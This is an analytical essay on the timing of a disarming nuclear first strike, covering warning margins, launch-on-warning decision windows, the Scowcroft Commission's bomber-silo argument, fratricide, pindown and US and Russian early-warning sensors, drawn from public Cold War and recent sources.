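# Timing and Warning in a Disarming Nuclear Strike

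## What is a disarming strike, and what counts as warning of one?

A disarming strike is a first attack meant to destroy so much of an opponent's nuclear force that the opponent cannot do serious damage in return. Strategists also call it a splendid first strike. Nobody has ever attempted one against a nuclear-armed state, but since the 1950s states have hardened, hidden and scattered their nuclear weapons largely to make such an attack hopeless.

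An attacker would have to find the victim's weapons and destroy them quickly enough. Ballistic missiles arrive in well under an hour and bombers take several hours, so the first launch or explosion may alert forces that have not yet been hit. The feasibility of a disarming strike depends heavily on whether the attacker can hit every target before the victim can make use of any warning.

### Why a few survivors may be enough

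A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still respond with a devastating one. When two rivals both have this capability, attacking first is suicidal. An attacker therefore gains little by destroying most of its rival's force if the surviving weapons can still devastate the attacker.

Estimates differ on how many surviving weapons are enough to deter a disarming strike. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace noted that a single missile submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, and argued that one escaped boat would probably deny the attacker any meaningful victory. An earlier estimate was higher. According to a University of Illinois glossary, Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary for most of the 1960s, reportedly thought 400 deliverable "equivalent megatons" were enough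 to deter the Soviet Union. A warhead's equivalent megatonnage is calculated by raising its yield in megatons to the power of two-thirds, because the area a bomb destroys grows more slowly than its yield. If Winter-Levy's 200 warheads yielded 100 kilotons each, they would total about 43 equivalent megatons, roughly a ninth of McNamara's figure.

But McNamara was naming an amount that would be enough, which may be more than the minimum. A smaller amount seems to have deterred President Kennedy. In 1963, when the United States was still well ahead in nuclear weapons, he was briefed on a study of what would follow if either side struck first. The study put American casualties at 30 million, and Kennedy concluded that striking first was "not possible for us", according to records that the National Security Archive (2019) published. There is no agreed threshold, since it depends on what a particular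 leader would risk and for what purpose.

### The targets, and which of them can move

The United States keeps a triad of land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), submarines carrying submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs), and bombers. Britain has only submarines. Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks. Having different kinds of weapons helps protect a nuclear force because an attacker must solve several different problems at once. A Cold War paper from the Congressional Research Service, which briefs the US Congress, argued that the triad forced the Soviet Union to spread its resources thinner, and that the strengths of one kind of weapon made up for the weaknesses of another.

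*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study ordered by Congress, offers a useful test for sorting the targets. It says that a president faces a choice between using weapons and losing them when three conditions all hold: warning has arrived that the weapons are under threat, nobody can move them to safety, and a strike with them can still be ordered and carried out.

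Missiles in silos meet all three conditions. A silo is a hardened underground launch tube at a fixed, known location. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) on strategic forces counted 400 deployed US Minuteman missiles and 450 silos. A missile can leave its silo only by being fired. If it is fired in time, the incoming warhead hits an empty silo, as Burr (2001) pointed out in *Launch on Warning*.

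Bomber bases are just as fixed and much less hardened against attack, but the aircraft can take off. Commanders can also recall bombers in flight, which they can't do with ballistic missiles. Sending up bombers on a doubtful warning may waste fuel and perhaps alarm the other side, but firing an ICBM on the same warning would start a nuclear war.

A submarine in port is a stationary target and needs time to get away. At sea it is the hardest target of all, because seawater is almost opaque to radar, modern boats are extremely quiet, and the search area covers tens of millions of square miles. Chambers and colleagues judge American submarines on patrol highly survivable with current technology, so their crews have no need to fire early. Mobile launchers also become harder to target when they leave their garrisons, which are at known locations. Once dispersed, they keep moving and can hide under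 netting or bridges and in tunnels.

The remaining targets make up nuclear command and control: the sensors, command posts, people and communications through which a state detects an attack and orders a reply. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that American command and control consists of 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems. Destroying some of them might prevent orders from reaching intact weapons. The big radars and headquarters cannot move, though the United States backs up its headquarters with aircraft. Knight-Boyle (2025) reports in *All the King's Weapons* that one airborne command post is always ready to take off within minutes, and that another type of aircraft can launch the Minuteman force if the underground control centres fail.

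Silo missiles are the only weapons that a government must either launch or lose. It can save bombers, and submarines and trucks still at base, by moving them, and it can do that on much weaker evidence than it would need to launch. The number already moved varies from day to day. In a crisis, a state can put more submarines to sea and disperse its aircraft, so an attack that looked tempting a week earlier may look much worse.

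### How long the weapons take

The missile times below come from the Congressional Research Service primer on the authority to launch nuclear weapons. The times in the other two rows are calculated from an assumed speed of about 850 kilometres an hour, close to an airliner's.

| Weapon | Typical flight time | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM | About 30 minutes | Fired from Russia at the United States |
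| SLBM | About 15 minutes | Fired from waters near the target country |
| Cruise missile | About 1 to 3 hours | 1,000 to 2,500 km, subsonic |
| Bomber | About 8 to 11 hours | 7,000 to 9,000 km, subsonic |

These numbers are approximate and depend heavily on distance. A subsonic cruise missile fired from 250 kilometres away would arrive in under 20 minutes, and a bomber carrying cruise missiles does not have to fly all the way to the target.

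At first, only the longest times in the table applied. In the late 1940s the US Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, planned on taking 45 days to go to war, and by the early 1960s it had cut that to 15 minutes (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975, *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*). In between, the United States and Canada built a chain of radars across the Arctic, the Distant Early Warning Line, to give at least two hours' notice of supersonic bombers. The US Air Force took over the line in August 1957, the same year the ICBM appeared and made it nearly irrelevant. Much of the line stayed in service to watch for bombers following up a missile attack, but a separate set of radars was used to detect the missiles themselves, and from the early 1960s these gave about fifteen minutes' notice. In 1960, planners at the National Security Council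 concluded that this was hardly enough time to assess the situation and make a decision. In 1961, McNamara told a senator that it was enough to assess the warning, confer, send the order and launch the alert bombers along with some of the missiles.

### Two kinds of warning

Strategic warning is evidence that someone is preparing an attack, such as an unusual number of missile submarines putting to sea during a crisis. Tactical warning is evidence that the attack has begun, such as a satellite detecting the heat of rising missiles.

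A 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, which now runs American nuclear forces, defines strategic warning as notice that hostilities "may be imminent", arriving anywhere from minutes to days or longer beforehand. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, objects that this definition mixes tactical warning, which is measured in minutes and tens of minutes, with strategic warning, which is measured in hours and days at least.

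Strategic warning comes early enough to send submarines to sea and disperse aircraft and missile trucks, but it is ambiguous. The same signs could mean an exercise, a bluff, or a rival taking precautions because it fears an attack itself. Tactical warning is much clearer evidence that something is in flight, but it leaves much less time to act. A target's warning margin is the time between the first reliable sign of attack and the arrival of the weapon aimed at that target. The margin varies by target because weapons are launched at different moments and have different flight times.

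### Three ways to answer

A government that learns it is under attack can reply at three different points.

Launch on warning means firing after detecting an attack but before any warhead has exploded. In such a case, satellites and radars detect hundreds of missiles heading for the silo fields, and the president orders the ICBMs launched while the incoming warheads are still in flight.

Launch after attack means firing surviving missiles when some warheads have exploded and others are still coming. For example, the president might fire silo-based missiles after a bomber base has been destroyed but before the silos are hit.

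Riding out an attack means that the president waits for the last explosion, finds out what is left, and then retaliates with submarines that were at sea.

A false alarm is most dangerous under the first posture because sensor data is the only evidence of an attack. Waiting for an explosion removes most of that danger, but the government must then rely on communications that are already under attack. Riding out the attack gives leaders the most time but requires the most from the surviving force.

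The literature also uses a fourth phrase, "launch under attack", in two senses, so it is worth checking which one an author means. During the Cold War, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff defined it exactly as they defined launch on warning. NTI's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* (2016) likewise uses it for missiles fired before the enemy's have struck. Burr, though, used it for a response permitted only after sensors had confirmed nuclear explosions. War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* argues, it seems correctly, that "launch on warning" is the accurate name for current American practice, because no sensor can tell whether an incoming warhead is armed.

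### From thirty minutes to a few

Thirty minutes of flight does not give a president thirty minutes to think. The part left for deciding is the decision window:

decision window = flight time − detection and assessment − sending the order and launching

Satellites detect a launch almost immediately, so detection can be counted as one minute. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016), military crews then have three or four minutes to judge whether the warning is genuine. A 1975 RAND report among the National Security Archive's documents estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. If the attacking ICBMs take 30 minutes to arrive, the president has 30 − 1 − 4 − 7 = 18 minutes to decide.

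The president would have less than those 18 minutes to decide, because somebody must first reach the president, gather the advisers and explain the options. The president may also want a second kind of sensor to confirm what the satellites saw. Knight-Boyle puts radar detection of an ICBM at roughly ten minutes after launch, depending on where it came from. Waiting for the radar leaves 30 − 10 − 7 = 13 minutes. Subtracting a few more for assessment and briefing gives about the figure in the Congressional Research Service's primer, which reports that some analysts expect the president to have less than ten minutes.

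Other published figures range more widely. War on the Rocks gives between zero and 20 minutes, and Burr, describing a false alarm under President Carter, gives three to seven. These figures do not necessarily conflict, because they depend on when the clock starts and which weapons are incoming. For a submarine missile with a 15-minute flight, the first sum becomes 15 − 1 − 4 − 7 = 3 minutes, which would also have to include any time needed to wake the president.

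These numbers measure only how long a president has to fire the silo missiles before they are destroyed. A president can choose not to fire them, and the submarines at sea would survive the attack. Chambers and colleagues think the pressure to fire would be severe only in a massive attack that looked likely to succeed, which they consider extremely unlikely.

The same subtraction works for the other targets, but each has a different response time. Bomber crews need time to get airborne and clear of the base, trucks need time to get well away from their garrisons, and submarines in port need longer still. An attack can hit a target before it responds only if the warning margin there is shorter than the time the target needs to fire or escape. To disarm the victim, the attacker must do this at nearly every target at once, and must also find the submarines and trucks that have already left.

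## Why is it hard to surprise bombers and missile silos at the same time?

During the 1970s, Soviet ICBMs became accurate enough to threaten American silos, and Washington could not agree on what to do about it. *Modernizing U.S. Strategic Offensive Forces* (Cavaiola and Dombey, 1983), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, counts more than 30 plans for basing a new missile, the MX, where it might survive, all of which successive administrations rejected.

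In January 1983 President Reagan gave the problem to a panel under Brent Scowcroft, a retired general. The President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983), or Scowcroft Commission, reported that April. It accepted that the Soviet Union could probably destroy almost all of the 1,047 American silos with only part of its ICBM force, but still recommended putting a hundred MX missiles into existing silos.

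Some of the Commission's reasons were political, such as showing resolve before arms talks, but it also had a military reason based on timing. A Soviet attacker would have wanted to destroy both the bombers and the silos, and the missiles suited to each job took different times to arrive. The Commission argued that no launch schedule would catch both by surprise.

### The Scowcroft argument

Soviet submarines near the American coast could hit a bomber base within minutes, but their missiles were too inaccurate to do much harm to a silo. Leitenberg (1985), in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, gives a warhead from the Soviet SS-N-18 submarine missile a 3.5 to 13 percent chance of destroying a target built to withstand 1,000 pounds per square inch of blast pressure. American silos were nominally twice as strong. Only ICBMs posed a serious threat to the silos, and they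 took about half an hour to arrive.

Suppose the attacker wants every warhead to explode at the same moment. The ICBMs have farther to travel, so they must launch before the submarine missiles. American satellites detect the ICBMs rising, the bombers on alert take off, and most of them are far away when the submarine missiles reach their bases.

If the attacker instead launches everything at once, hoping to catch more bombers on the ground, the submarine missiles explode on the bomber bases while the ICBMs are still in flight. According to the Commission, the United States would then have "over a quarter of an hour" in which it had already suffered nuclear explosions and still had its silo missiles. Soviet planners could have no confidence that a president would not launch them.

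The Commission called this reply "launch after attack" and distinguished it from launch on warning, since nobody could mistake the destruction of several air bases for a false alarm. Cavaiola and Dombey record that critics feared valuable missiles in vulnerable silos might tempt the Soviet Union to strike first in a crisis. The distinction was therefore also useful politically, because the Commission could answer that the bombers made the silos much less vulnerable than they looked.

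Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, had used a similar phrase, "launch on impact", for firing after explosions on or above the ICBM fields. The Commission's version is easier for the defender because the explosions happen elsewhere and leave the silos intact.

### The two attacks, minute by minute

Suppose an ICBM takes 30 minutes to reach its target and an SLBM takes 12. The SLBM time is a little shorter than the 15 minutes used earlier and assumes a submarine fairly close to the coast. Suppose also that satellites detect a launch after one minute and that, as before, a silo missile needs seven minutes from the president's decision to get clear.

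| Minute | All warheads explode together | All missiles launch together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ICBMs launch | ICBMs and SLBMs launch |
| 1 | Satellites detect the ICBMs and alert bombers start to respond | Satellites detect both and alert bombers start to respond |
| 12 | Nothing has exploded | SLBMs explode on bomber bases |
| 18 | SLBMs launch | Silos are still intact |
| 23 | Last chance to order the silo missiles out, with no explosion yet | Last chance to order the silo missiles out, 11 minutes after the first explosions |
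| 30 | Everything explodes | ICBMs explode on the silos |

When all the warheads explode together, every target has the same warning margin:

margin = longest flight time − detection delay = 30 − 1 = 29 minutes

When all the missiles launch together, the bomber bases have only 12 − 1 = 11 minutes. The silos still have 29, and for much of that time the president has proof of an attack. Counted from the first explosion, the target that the attacker hits last has:

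time after first explosion = longest flight time − shortest flight time = 30 − 12 = 18 minutes

That matches the Commission's "over a quarter of an hour".

An attacker might try a compromise, such as launching the SLBMs nine minutes after the ICBMs. The SLBMs then explode at minute 21, which gives the bombers 20 minutes of warning and leaves the silos nine minutes after the first explosion. Each minute of delay gives the bombers one more minute and the silos one less, so the total stays at 29 minutes for any delay between zero and 18 minutes. Launching the SLBMs before the ICBMs is worse for the attacker, because the bombers still get 11 minutes and the silos get more than 18.

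The attacker could avoid this problem with a fast weapon for every target that could fire or escape within the half hour. If SLBMs could destroy silos as well as bomber bases, the attacker could leave ICBMs out of the opening strike. The longest flight time would fall to 12 minutes, every target would have an 11-minute margin, and the gap after the first explosion would disappear. If the attacker had enough fast warheads for the bomber bases but only half the silos, the 18-minute gap would remain for the other half.

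The Commission expected SLBMs to be accurate enough to threaten hardened targets in the 1990s, and it warned that silos might not remain reasonably survivable beyond the end of the century, even with the bombers' help. The United States reached that accuracy first. Leitenberg cites a forecast that one warhead from the American Trident II, which entered service in 1990, would have a 74 percent chance of destroying a target hardened to 1,000 pounds per square inch, which the SS-N-18 would nearly always fail to destroy. The attacker's dilemma protected silos only while its submarine missiles were inaccurate, so this protection weakened for Soviet silos before American ones.

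### The bombers gain more than the silos

The two attacks do not seem equally unattractive, judging by simulated bomber takeoff times, although the Commission presented them as roughly equal. Cavaiola and Dombey simulated a submarine attack on the American bomber bases, allowing 90 seconds for detection and warning. On an ordinary day, the first alert bomber took off 6.5 minutes after the first missile left the water. In a crisis, with crews closer to their aircraft, it took off after 2.2 minutes.

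The study calculated that in 1983, 94 percent of the alert bombers would escape on an ordinary day and 85 percent in a crisis, when Soviet submarines were assumed to have moved closer. More of the whole force would survive in a crisis, however, because many more bombers would be on alert. The study puts about 30 percent of the force on alert on an ordinary day and 95 percent in a crisis, and assumes that the attack destroys every bomber not on alert. About 28 percent of the whole force would therefore survive on an ordinary day (0.30 × 0.94) and 81 percent in a crisis (0.95 × 0.85).

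On these figures, an attacker who launches everything together destroys only 6 to 15 percent of the alert bombers. Holding the submarines back would sacrifice only that gain, and it would mean no explosions on American soil until the silos were hit. A calculating planner would probably hold them back. The president could then save the silo missiles only by launching on warning, which the Commission said its argument did not require.

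The Commission conceded in a footnote that its claim that silo missiles would be available for use excludes one kind of surprise attack, in which thousands of warheads head for the ICBM fields and no submarine missiles explode early on the bomber bases. To deter that attack, it relied on the other American forces and the uncertainties any Soviet planner would face. This is a fair answer, since the alert bombers and the submarines at sea would survive and the strike would not be disarming. But the exception means the timing argument is much stronger for the bombers than for the silos.

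An early strike on the bomber bases is more tempting when the bombers are slow to get away. In the worst case that Cavaiola and Dombey modeled for 1983, crews reacted slowly in a crisis, Soviet missiles flew a flatter, faster path, and only 16 percent of the alert bombers escaped. An attacker who could expect that result would have a strong reason to hit the bases early, but doing so would give the defender a quarter of an hour to launch its silo missiles.

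The argument also depends on some bombers being on alert. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush took American bombers off constant alert. If no aircraft are armed, fuelled and crewed, a surprise attacker has no need to hurry, because the bombers will still be on the ground at minute 30. The attacker can then time the strike for the silos alone. In a crisis the bombers would go back on alert and the dilemma would return, so the argument now applies more to an attack during a crisis than to one in ordinary peacetime.

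### Earlier versions

The idea was circulating before 1983. In *Counterforce Strategy*, Senator Muskie (1974) put into the Congressional Record an article by Ted Greenwood and Michael Nacht that described what it called the "empty hole problem": a victim might launch much of its missile force before the attacking warheads arrived. Greenwood and Nacht added that bombers could take off on warning and that submarines would survive in any case. They made most of the Commission's argument but did not include its comparison of the different missiles' flight times.

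Other writers in the 1970s were arguing about what an attack on the silos would achieve. Paul Nitze, a former arms negotiator, thought that the Soviet Union could destroy a large part of the American ICBM force with a small part of its own. In Leitenberg's summary, Nitze expected the president to hold back afterwards because the Soviet Union would have enough missiles left to destroy American cities, and it could then use the prospect of such an exchange for blackmail. Nitze's argument depends on the ICBMs still being in their silos when the warheads arrive. The Scowcroft argument challenges that assumption but not Nitze's claim that the president would hold back, since a president with 18 minutes to fire might still be afraid to.

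In 1976, John Steinbruner and Thomas Garwin argued that the usual estimates of silo losses left out the practical difficulties of a very large attack, especially the interference between one warhead and the next. They asked, as the Commission later did, whether an attacker could carry out in practice an attack that seemed easy in the calculations.

By the 1980s the strategist Desmond Ball, whom Leitenberg quotes, was calling this the "well-known synergistic feature of the US Triad". Ball's claim is that no attack can hit bombers, ICBMs and submarines together without giving some of them warning. That is true, but including submarines slightly overstates the value of warning, because submarines at sea are protected by being hard to find and would hardly need it.

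Nobody designed the triad to produce this effect. Fay (2013) argues that it grew out of competition between the military services and that the strategic arguments came later, to justify it. The Commission says that the triad was partly the result of "an historical evolution". This history is a good reason to be suspicious of claims that the United States needs exactly three kinds of force, but it doesn't affect the timing argument, which depends only on how long the missiles take to arrive and what they can destroy.

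### How many warheads would survive?

The best public estimate from the time is again Cavaiola and Dombey's. They assumed the Soviet Union would launch its ICBMs and SLBMs together, and the United States would ride out the attack without firing any silo missiles. Their totals therefore don't account for American ICBMs that could be launched during that quarter of an hour.

| Year | Warheads before the attack | Survivors with warning | Survivors without warning |
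|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 8,800 | 6,000 | About 3,600 |
| 1990 (projected) | About 14,000 | 9,900 | About 5,900 |
| 1996 (projected) | About 14,000 | 9,300 | About 5,600 |

The last column comes from their statement that an attack without warning would leave roughly 60 percent as many warheads. The projections assumed that Reagan's planned build-up would go ahead without arms control limits.

"Warning" in this table means strategic warning. The alert bombers receive tactical warning even in the column without strategic warning. Strategic warning makes almost no difference to the silos, because nearly all the ICBMs are ready to fire every day.

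For 1983, then, strategic warning made a difference of about 2,400 warheads. Launching the ICBMs within minutes of the first explosion could have made nearly as much difference. The American ICBM force carried about 2,150 warheads, and if nine in ten would otherwise have been lost, as the study assumed for the MX in 1990, launching in time would have saved about 1,900. This comparison shows why people argued so much about those few minutes, though it is rough because it applies a 1990 loss rate to the 1983 force.

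The study counts warheads that could be launched after the attack, some of which would then have failed or met Soviet air defenses. The lowest figure in the table is still 3,600, about eighteen times the 200 warheads on a single submarine, which Winter-Levy thinks would be enough to deny an attacker victory. The United States would have lost thousands of warheads in a surprise attack, but it would have been far from disarmed.

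### Fratricide

The discussion so far has assumed that all the silos are hit at the same instant. A real attack might take longer, because nuclear explosions can damage or destroy other warheads nearby, an effect strategists call fratricide.

An attacker would want to aim at least two warheads at each silo. If one warhead has an even chance of destroying a silo, two have a chance of 1 − (0.5 × 0.5), or 75 percent. Against 1,000 silos, the second warhead would cut the expected number of survivors from 500 to 250. Medalia (1981), in *Assessing the Options for Preserving ICBM Survivability*, adds that the two warheads should come from different missiles, so that one failed missile does not leave a silo untouched.

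But the first explosion may wreck the second warhead. According to Leitenberg, radiation can ruin the warhead's electronics almost at once, the shock wave follows, and then the warhead may run into rock and dust that the explosion has thrown up. High winds might not destroy it but could push it off course. He estimates that unless the two warheads explode at practically the same moment, the second has to arrive at least five minutes, and possibly as much as half an hour, after the first.

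The wait lengthens the warning margin of any silo that the first warhead misses:

margin of the last silos = longest flight time + wait − detection delay

With the earlier values, this is between 34 minutes (30 + 5 − 1) and 59 minutes (30 + 30 − 1). It also weakens the attacker's best option, because even if all the first warheads explode together, the surviving silo missiles now have at least five minutes in which the attack is beyond doubt. A missile needs seven minutes to get clear, so a five-minute wait would be too short for a president who only started deciding at the first explosion, but a longer one might be enough.

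Medalia describes two ways an attacker could try to avoid the wait. The attacker could have the explosions move across a missile field from one side to the other, or set off all the warheads in a field at about the same instant. Both methods need very precise coordination among thousands of warheads. Nobody can rehearse such an attack in full, and it would have to work almost perfectly the first time.

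In 1982 the Reagan administration proposed using fratricide as a defense. Its plan, called Dense Pack, would have put 100 MX missiles in silos so close together that the first attacking warheads to explode would destroy those arriving behind them. Congress was unconvinced and told the administration to reconsider, which led to the Scowcroft Commission. The Commission thought Dense Pack had some attractions but noted that it would depend on fratricide effects "that are not fully understood".

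That is the main doubt about fratricide, and it means neither the attacker nor the defender can be sure whether it would happen. The dust and debris might also damage the defender's own missiles as they climbed out, which would make the extra minutes worth less than the formula suggests.

Analysts also disagree about the size of the effect. Leitenberg reports an estimate by Kosta Tsipis and colleagues that a surprise attack would most probably destroy 35 to 50 percent of American ICBMs. A 1983 Air Force paper implied losses of 65 to 90 percent. But Tsipis and colleagues assumed that fratricide would destroy only 5 percent of the attacker's warheads, so their lower estimate must be due more to other doubts, such as those about the accuracy and reliability of Soviet missiles.

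Medalia also reports the objection that the United States should not rely on Soviet planners' difficulties to protect its ICBMs, because deterrence depends on the planners' own estimate of their chances, and they might believe they had solved the problem. This seems right as advice to a defender who can afford better protection, but it does not make the attacker's problem any easier.

### Pindown

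If the victim's best chance is to fire during the gap, the attacker may try to keep the missiles from leaving. The usual suggestion is pindown, which means exploding a series of nuclear weapons high above the missile fields so that radiation would damage any missile climbing through the area. The missiles would be safe in their silos but unable to leave until the ICBMs arrived to destroy them. The explosions would have to begin early, so SLBMs are the obvious weapons to use.

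In principle, this would solve the attacker's problem, because the SLBMs could hit the bomber bases at minute 12 and the silo missiles would be unable to launch for the next 18 minutes. It might also keep them from launching during the wait that fratricide imposes between the first and second warheads.

There are several reasons to doubt that pindown would work. It can start only when the first SLBMs arrive, so it cannot stop missiles that a president has already launched on warning. It then has to continue without a break over several widely separated U.S. missile fields, because each explosion affects a limited area for a limited time and a pause over any field could let missiles out. This would use up warheads that the attacker also needs for the bomber bases.

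The attacker's own ICBM warheads must come down through the same part of the sky as the high-altitude explosions. If the explosions continue too long, they may damage those warheads, and if they stop too soon, the defender has a last chance to launch. Neither side knows exactly how much radiation a rising missile can survive, and nobody has tried the tactic. A defender whose missiles are tougher than the attacker expects might be able to launch them during the explosions.

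So pindown would replace one timing problem with another that is at least as demanding. It weakens the Scowcroft argument somewhat, because a president could no longer be sure that missiles launched in the gap would get through. But the attacker couldn't be sure of stopping them either, and would be risking its country's survival by trying. Pindown also would not affect bombers already in the air or submarines at sea.

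### Who gives the order?

A more serious objection is that the 18 minutes are useful only if someone can order a launch and the crews can receive the order. *Command, Control, and Communications*, a chapter from a study of where to base the MX, notes that a missile force that survives an attack is useless unless the means to command it also survive. The SLBM strikes that would convince the president that an attack is real could also kill the president or cut the links to the launch crews.

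Cavaiola and Dombey expected the Soviets to aim some of their submarine missiles at command posts and communications, but they explicitly assumed in their totals that the command system could still direct a reply. They warned that large parts of the American force might be useless if it couldn't. The Commission made command its first defense priority and set the goal that no attacker should be reasonably confident of cutting the president off from the forces. It did not claim that the United States had already reached that goal.

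Ball tried to extend the timing argument to the warning system. The radars, satellites and ground stations are in different places, so an attacker would struggle to destroy them all at once, and any that remained could report on the attack. Losing all of them together would also be a kind of warning. Leitenberg accepts this but points out that nobody had said how the government should respond to such a warning. He also thinks the command system is far more vulnerable to nuclear attack than the weapons are.

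The objection weakens the missile half of the Scowcroft argument more than the bomber half. Commanders could send alert bombers into the air on their own authority because they could call the bombers back. Launching the ICBMs required an order from the president or a lawful successor. If the explosions at minute 12 left nobody able to give that order in the next 11 minutes, the ICBMs would still be in their silos at minute 30.

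## How soon would the United States, Russia and China see an attack?

The calculations so far assume that satellites detect a missile one minute after launch. That is a reasonable estimate for the United States. Russia has so few warning satellites that it might have to wait for its radars to detect the attack, and China is still building its warning system. Each minute of delay in detection reduces every target's warning margin by a minute.

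### Heat and radar echoes

A large missile's engines burn for three to five minutes, and infrared sensors can detect the hot exhaust from tens of thousands of kilometres away. Water vapour and carbon dioxide in the lower atmosphere absorb much of the radiation, so a satellite gets a clear view only once the missile has climbed above the clouds and the densest air, about a minute after launch. After the engines stop, the missile coasts through space as a small, cool object, which most warning satellites cannot follow.

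A ground radar finds the missile itself by bouncing radio waves off it. Operators can then track it precisely and calculate where it will land, but they have to wait for it to rise above the horizon. If the Earth's radius is R (about 6,370 kilometres) and the missile is at height h, the radar can detect it no farther away, measured along the ground, than:

distance = R × arccos(R ÷ (R + h)), with the angle in radians

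An aircraft at an altitude of 10 kilometres comes into view about 360 kilometres away, a missile at 200 kilometres about 1,600 kilometres away, and a missile at 1,200 kilometres about 3,600 kilometres away.

An ICBM flying 9,000 kilometres reaches its peak altitude of roughly 1,200 kilometres halfway along, still 4,500 kilometres from the target. A radar next to the target would therefore detect nothing for the first 15 minutes, so governments build warning radars as far towards the likely attacker as they can. A radar a few thousand kilometres closer to the launch site gains several minutes, which is consistent with Knight-Boyle's estimate of roughly ten minutes after launch for American radars.

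Submarine-launched missiles come into view sooner because they start closer. One fired 2,000 kilometres from a coastal radar has to climb only 200 or 300 kilometres to rise above the horizon, which takes perhaps four minutes.

### Why one kind of sensor is not enough

In June 1980, American command posts twice received false reports of a Soviet attack. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), the report of an investigation by two senators, also describes how much ambiguous data the system produced on ordinary days. Infrared sensors have to be sensitive enough to catch every launch, so they pick up other events in the atmosphere and on the ground that look like launches.

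Between January 1979 and June 1980, duty officers held 3,703 routine conferences, nearly seven a day, about detections that turned out to be harmless or about changes to the sensors. They held another 147, about two a week, about detections that might have threatened North America. Only four events led to a conference at the next level, which brings in senior officers. Nobody had ever convened a conference at the top level, which brings in the president.

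Radars also produce false alarms, but for different reasons. One of the four events, in October 1979, began when a radar on the Pacific coast detected an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit and generated a false report of a submarine launch. A satellite designed to detect hot exhaust would not have detected the rocket body, because its engine was not running.

The United States therefore looks for agreement between two sensors that rely on different physical effects. Specialists call this dual phenomenology. A simple calculation shows how much it can help. Suppose the satellites falsely show an attack once a year, the radars also do so once a year, and each false picture lasts ten minutes. If the errors are independent, the two will overlap at a rate of:

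1 × 1 × (10 + 10) ÷ 525,600 minutes in a year ≈ once in 26,000 years

Satellite and radar errors may not be independent, because both streams of data pass through shared computers and communications. A fault there can defeat the check of one against the other. The June 1980 false alarms came from a faulty circuit in this shared equipment. Duty officers rejected them within minutes, partly because neither the satellites nor the radars had detected any missiles.

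Waiting for the second sensor also takes time. If satellites detect an ICBM attack at minute 1 and radars detect it at minute 10, confirmation takes nine minutes. For a submarine attack that the radars detect at minute 4, it takes three. The delay is longer for the ICBM attack, but those missiles also take longer to arrive, so leaders have more time to wait.

### The order of detection

Hart and Goldwater describe what would happen if the Soviet Union launched SLBMs and ICBMs together. The satellites would detect both shortly after launch. Within minutes, the coastal Pave Paws radars would pick up the SLBMs. Several minutes later, the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, a chain of northern radars, would pick up the ICBMs. Last, a radar in North Dakota would track the ICBM warheads on their way down.

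With the flight times used earlier, satellites would detect the missiles at minute 1, and radar would detect the SLBMs at about minute 4 and the ICBMs at about minute 10. The first SLBM warheads would explode at minute 15. So if everything worked, the president would have both satellite and radar evidence of the SLBMs and the ICBMs about five minutes before the first explosion.

In 1980 the satellites and Pave Paws sent their data directly to four command posts, while the other radars reported only to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which passed on its analysis. The senators did not explain the difference, but it makes sense for the missiles that arrive soonest to have the shortest reporting chain. They assumed that the SLBMs could destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts, so the full system might be available only until those missiles landed.

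### The United States

The main American warning satellites belong to the Space-Based Infrared System. The United States launched the system's six largest satellites between 2011 and 2022 into geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 kilometres high, where a satellite keeps pace with the Earth's rotation and always views the same region. Each can see about two-fifths of the Earth's surface. They view the far north at a very shallow angle, so the United States also has infrared sensors on satellites in elongated orbits that spend a long time over the Arctic.

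The Space Force ordered replacements for both kinds of orbit under a program called Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared. By 2025 the first launch had slipped into 2026. The delay matters less than it would in Russia, because the United States has more satellites in orbit, and most are younger than their predecessors were when they were retired.

A newer idea is to track missiles from low orbit. The Space Development Agency, now part of the Space Force, launched eight prototype tracking satellites in 2023 and 2024 and planned dozens more. A satellite passing over a missile at a height of 1,000 kilometres is about 36 times closer than a geosynchronous one, so the same object looks about 36² ≈ 1,300 times brighter. The added brightness should let the satellite follow a missile after its engines stop, or a glider that flies too low for distant radars to detect.

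The disadvantage of a low orbit is the small field of view. A satellite at 1,000 kilometres can see at most about 7 percent of the Earth's surface, so covering the globe would take at least 15 satellites even if their views did not overlap, and many more in practice.

These satellites would add little to the warning margin in an ordinary ICBM attack, since the older ones already detect the launch within about a minute. They would help most between about minute 4, when the exhaust disappears, and minute 10, when the radars take over. They are infrared sensors like the older ones, so a strict two-sensor rule would still require radar.

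The American radars have changed less. Five large ones, in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and England, do the jobs that the northern chain and Pave Paws did in 1980. The North Dakota radar and another at the western end of the Aleutian Islands are also still in use. Coverage is best to the north and off the Atlantic and Pacific coasts, and weaker to the south. According to FPRI (2026), a Philadelphia think tank, the Soviet Union deployed a weapon in 1967 that would have flown over Antarctica to avoid the northern radars. American satellites would now detect such a launch, but radar confirmation could come late.

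### Russia

Russia relies more on its radars. *Early warning*, a page on the analyst Pavel Podvig's website *Russian strategic nuclear forces*, lists 11 working radars of the modern Voronezh type at eight sites, from Kaliningrad on the Baltic to Mishelevka in Siberia. Several Soviet-built radars, including one in Belarus, cover the gaps, and another Voronezh is under construction at Olenegorsk in the Arctic.

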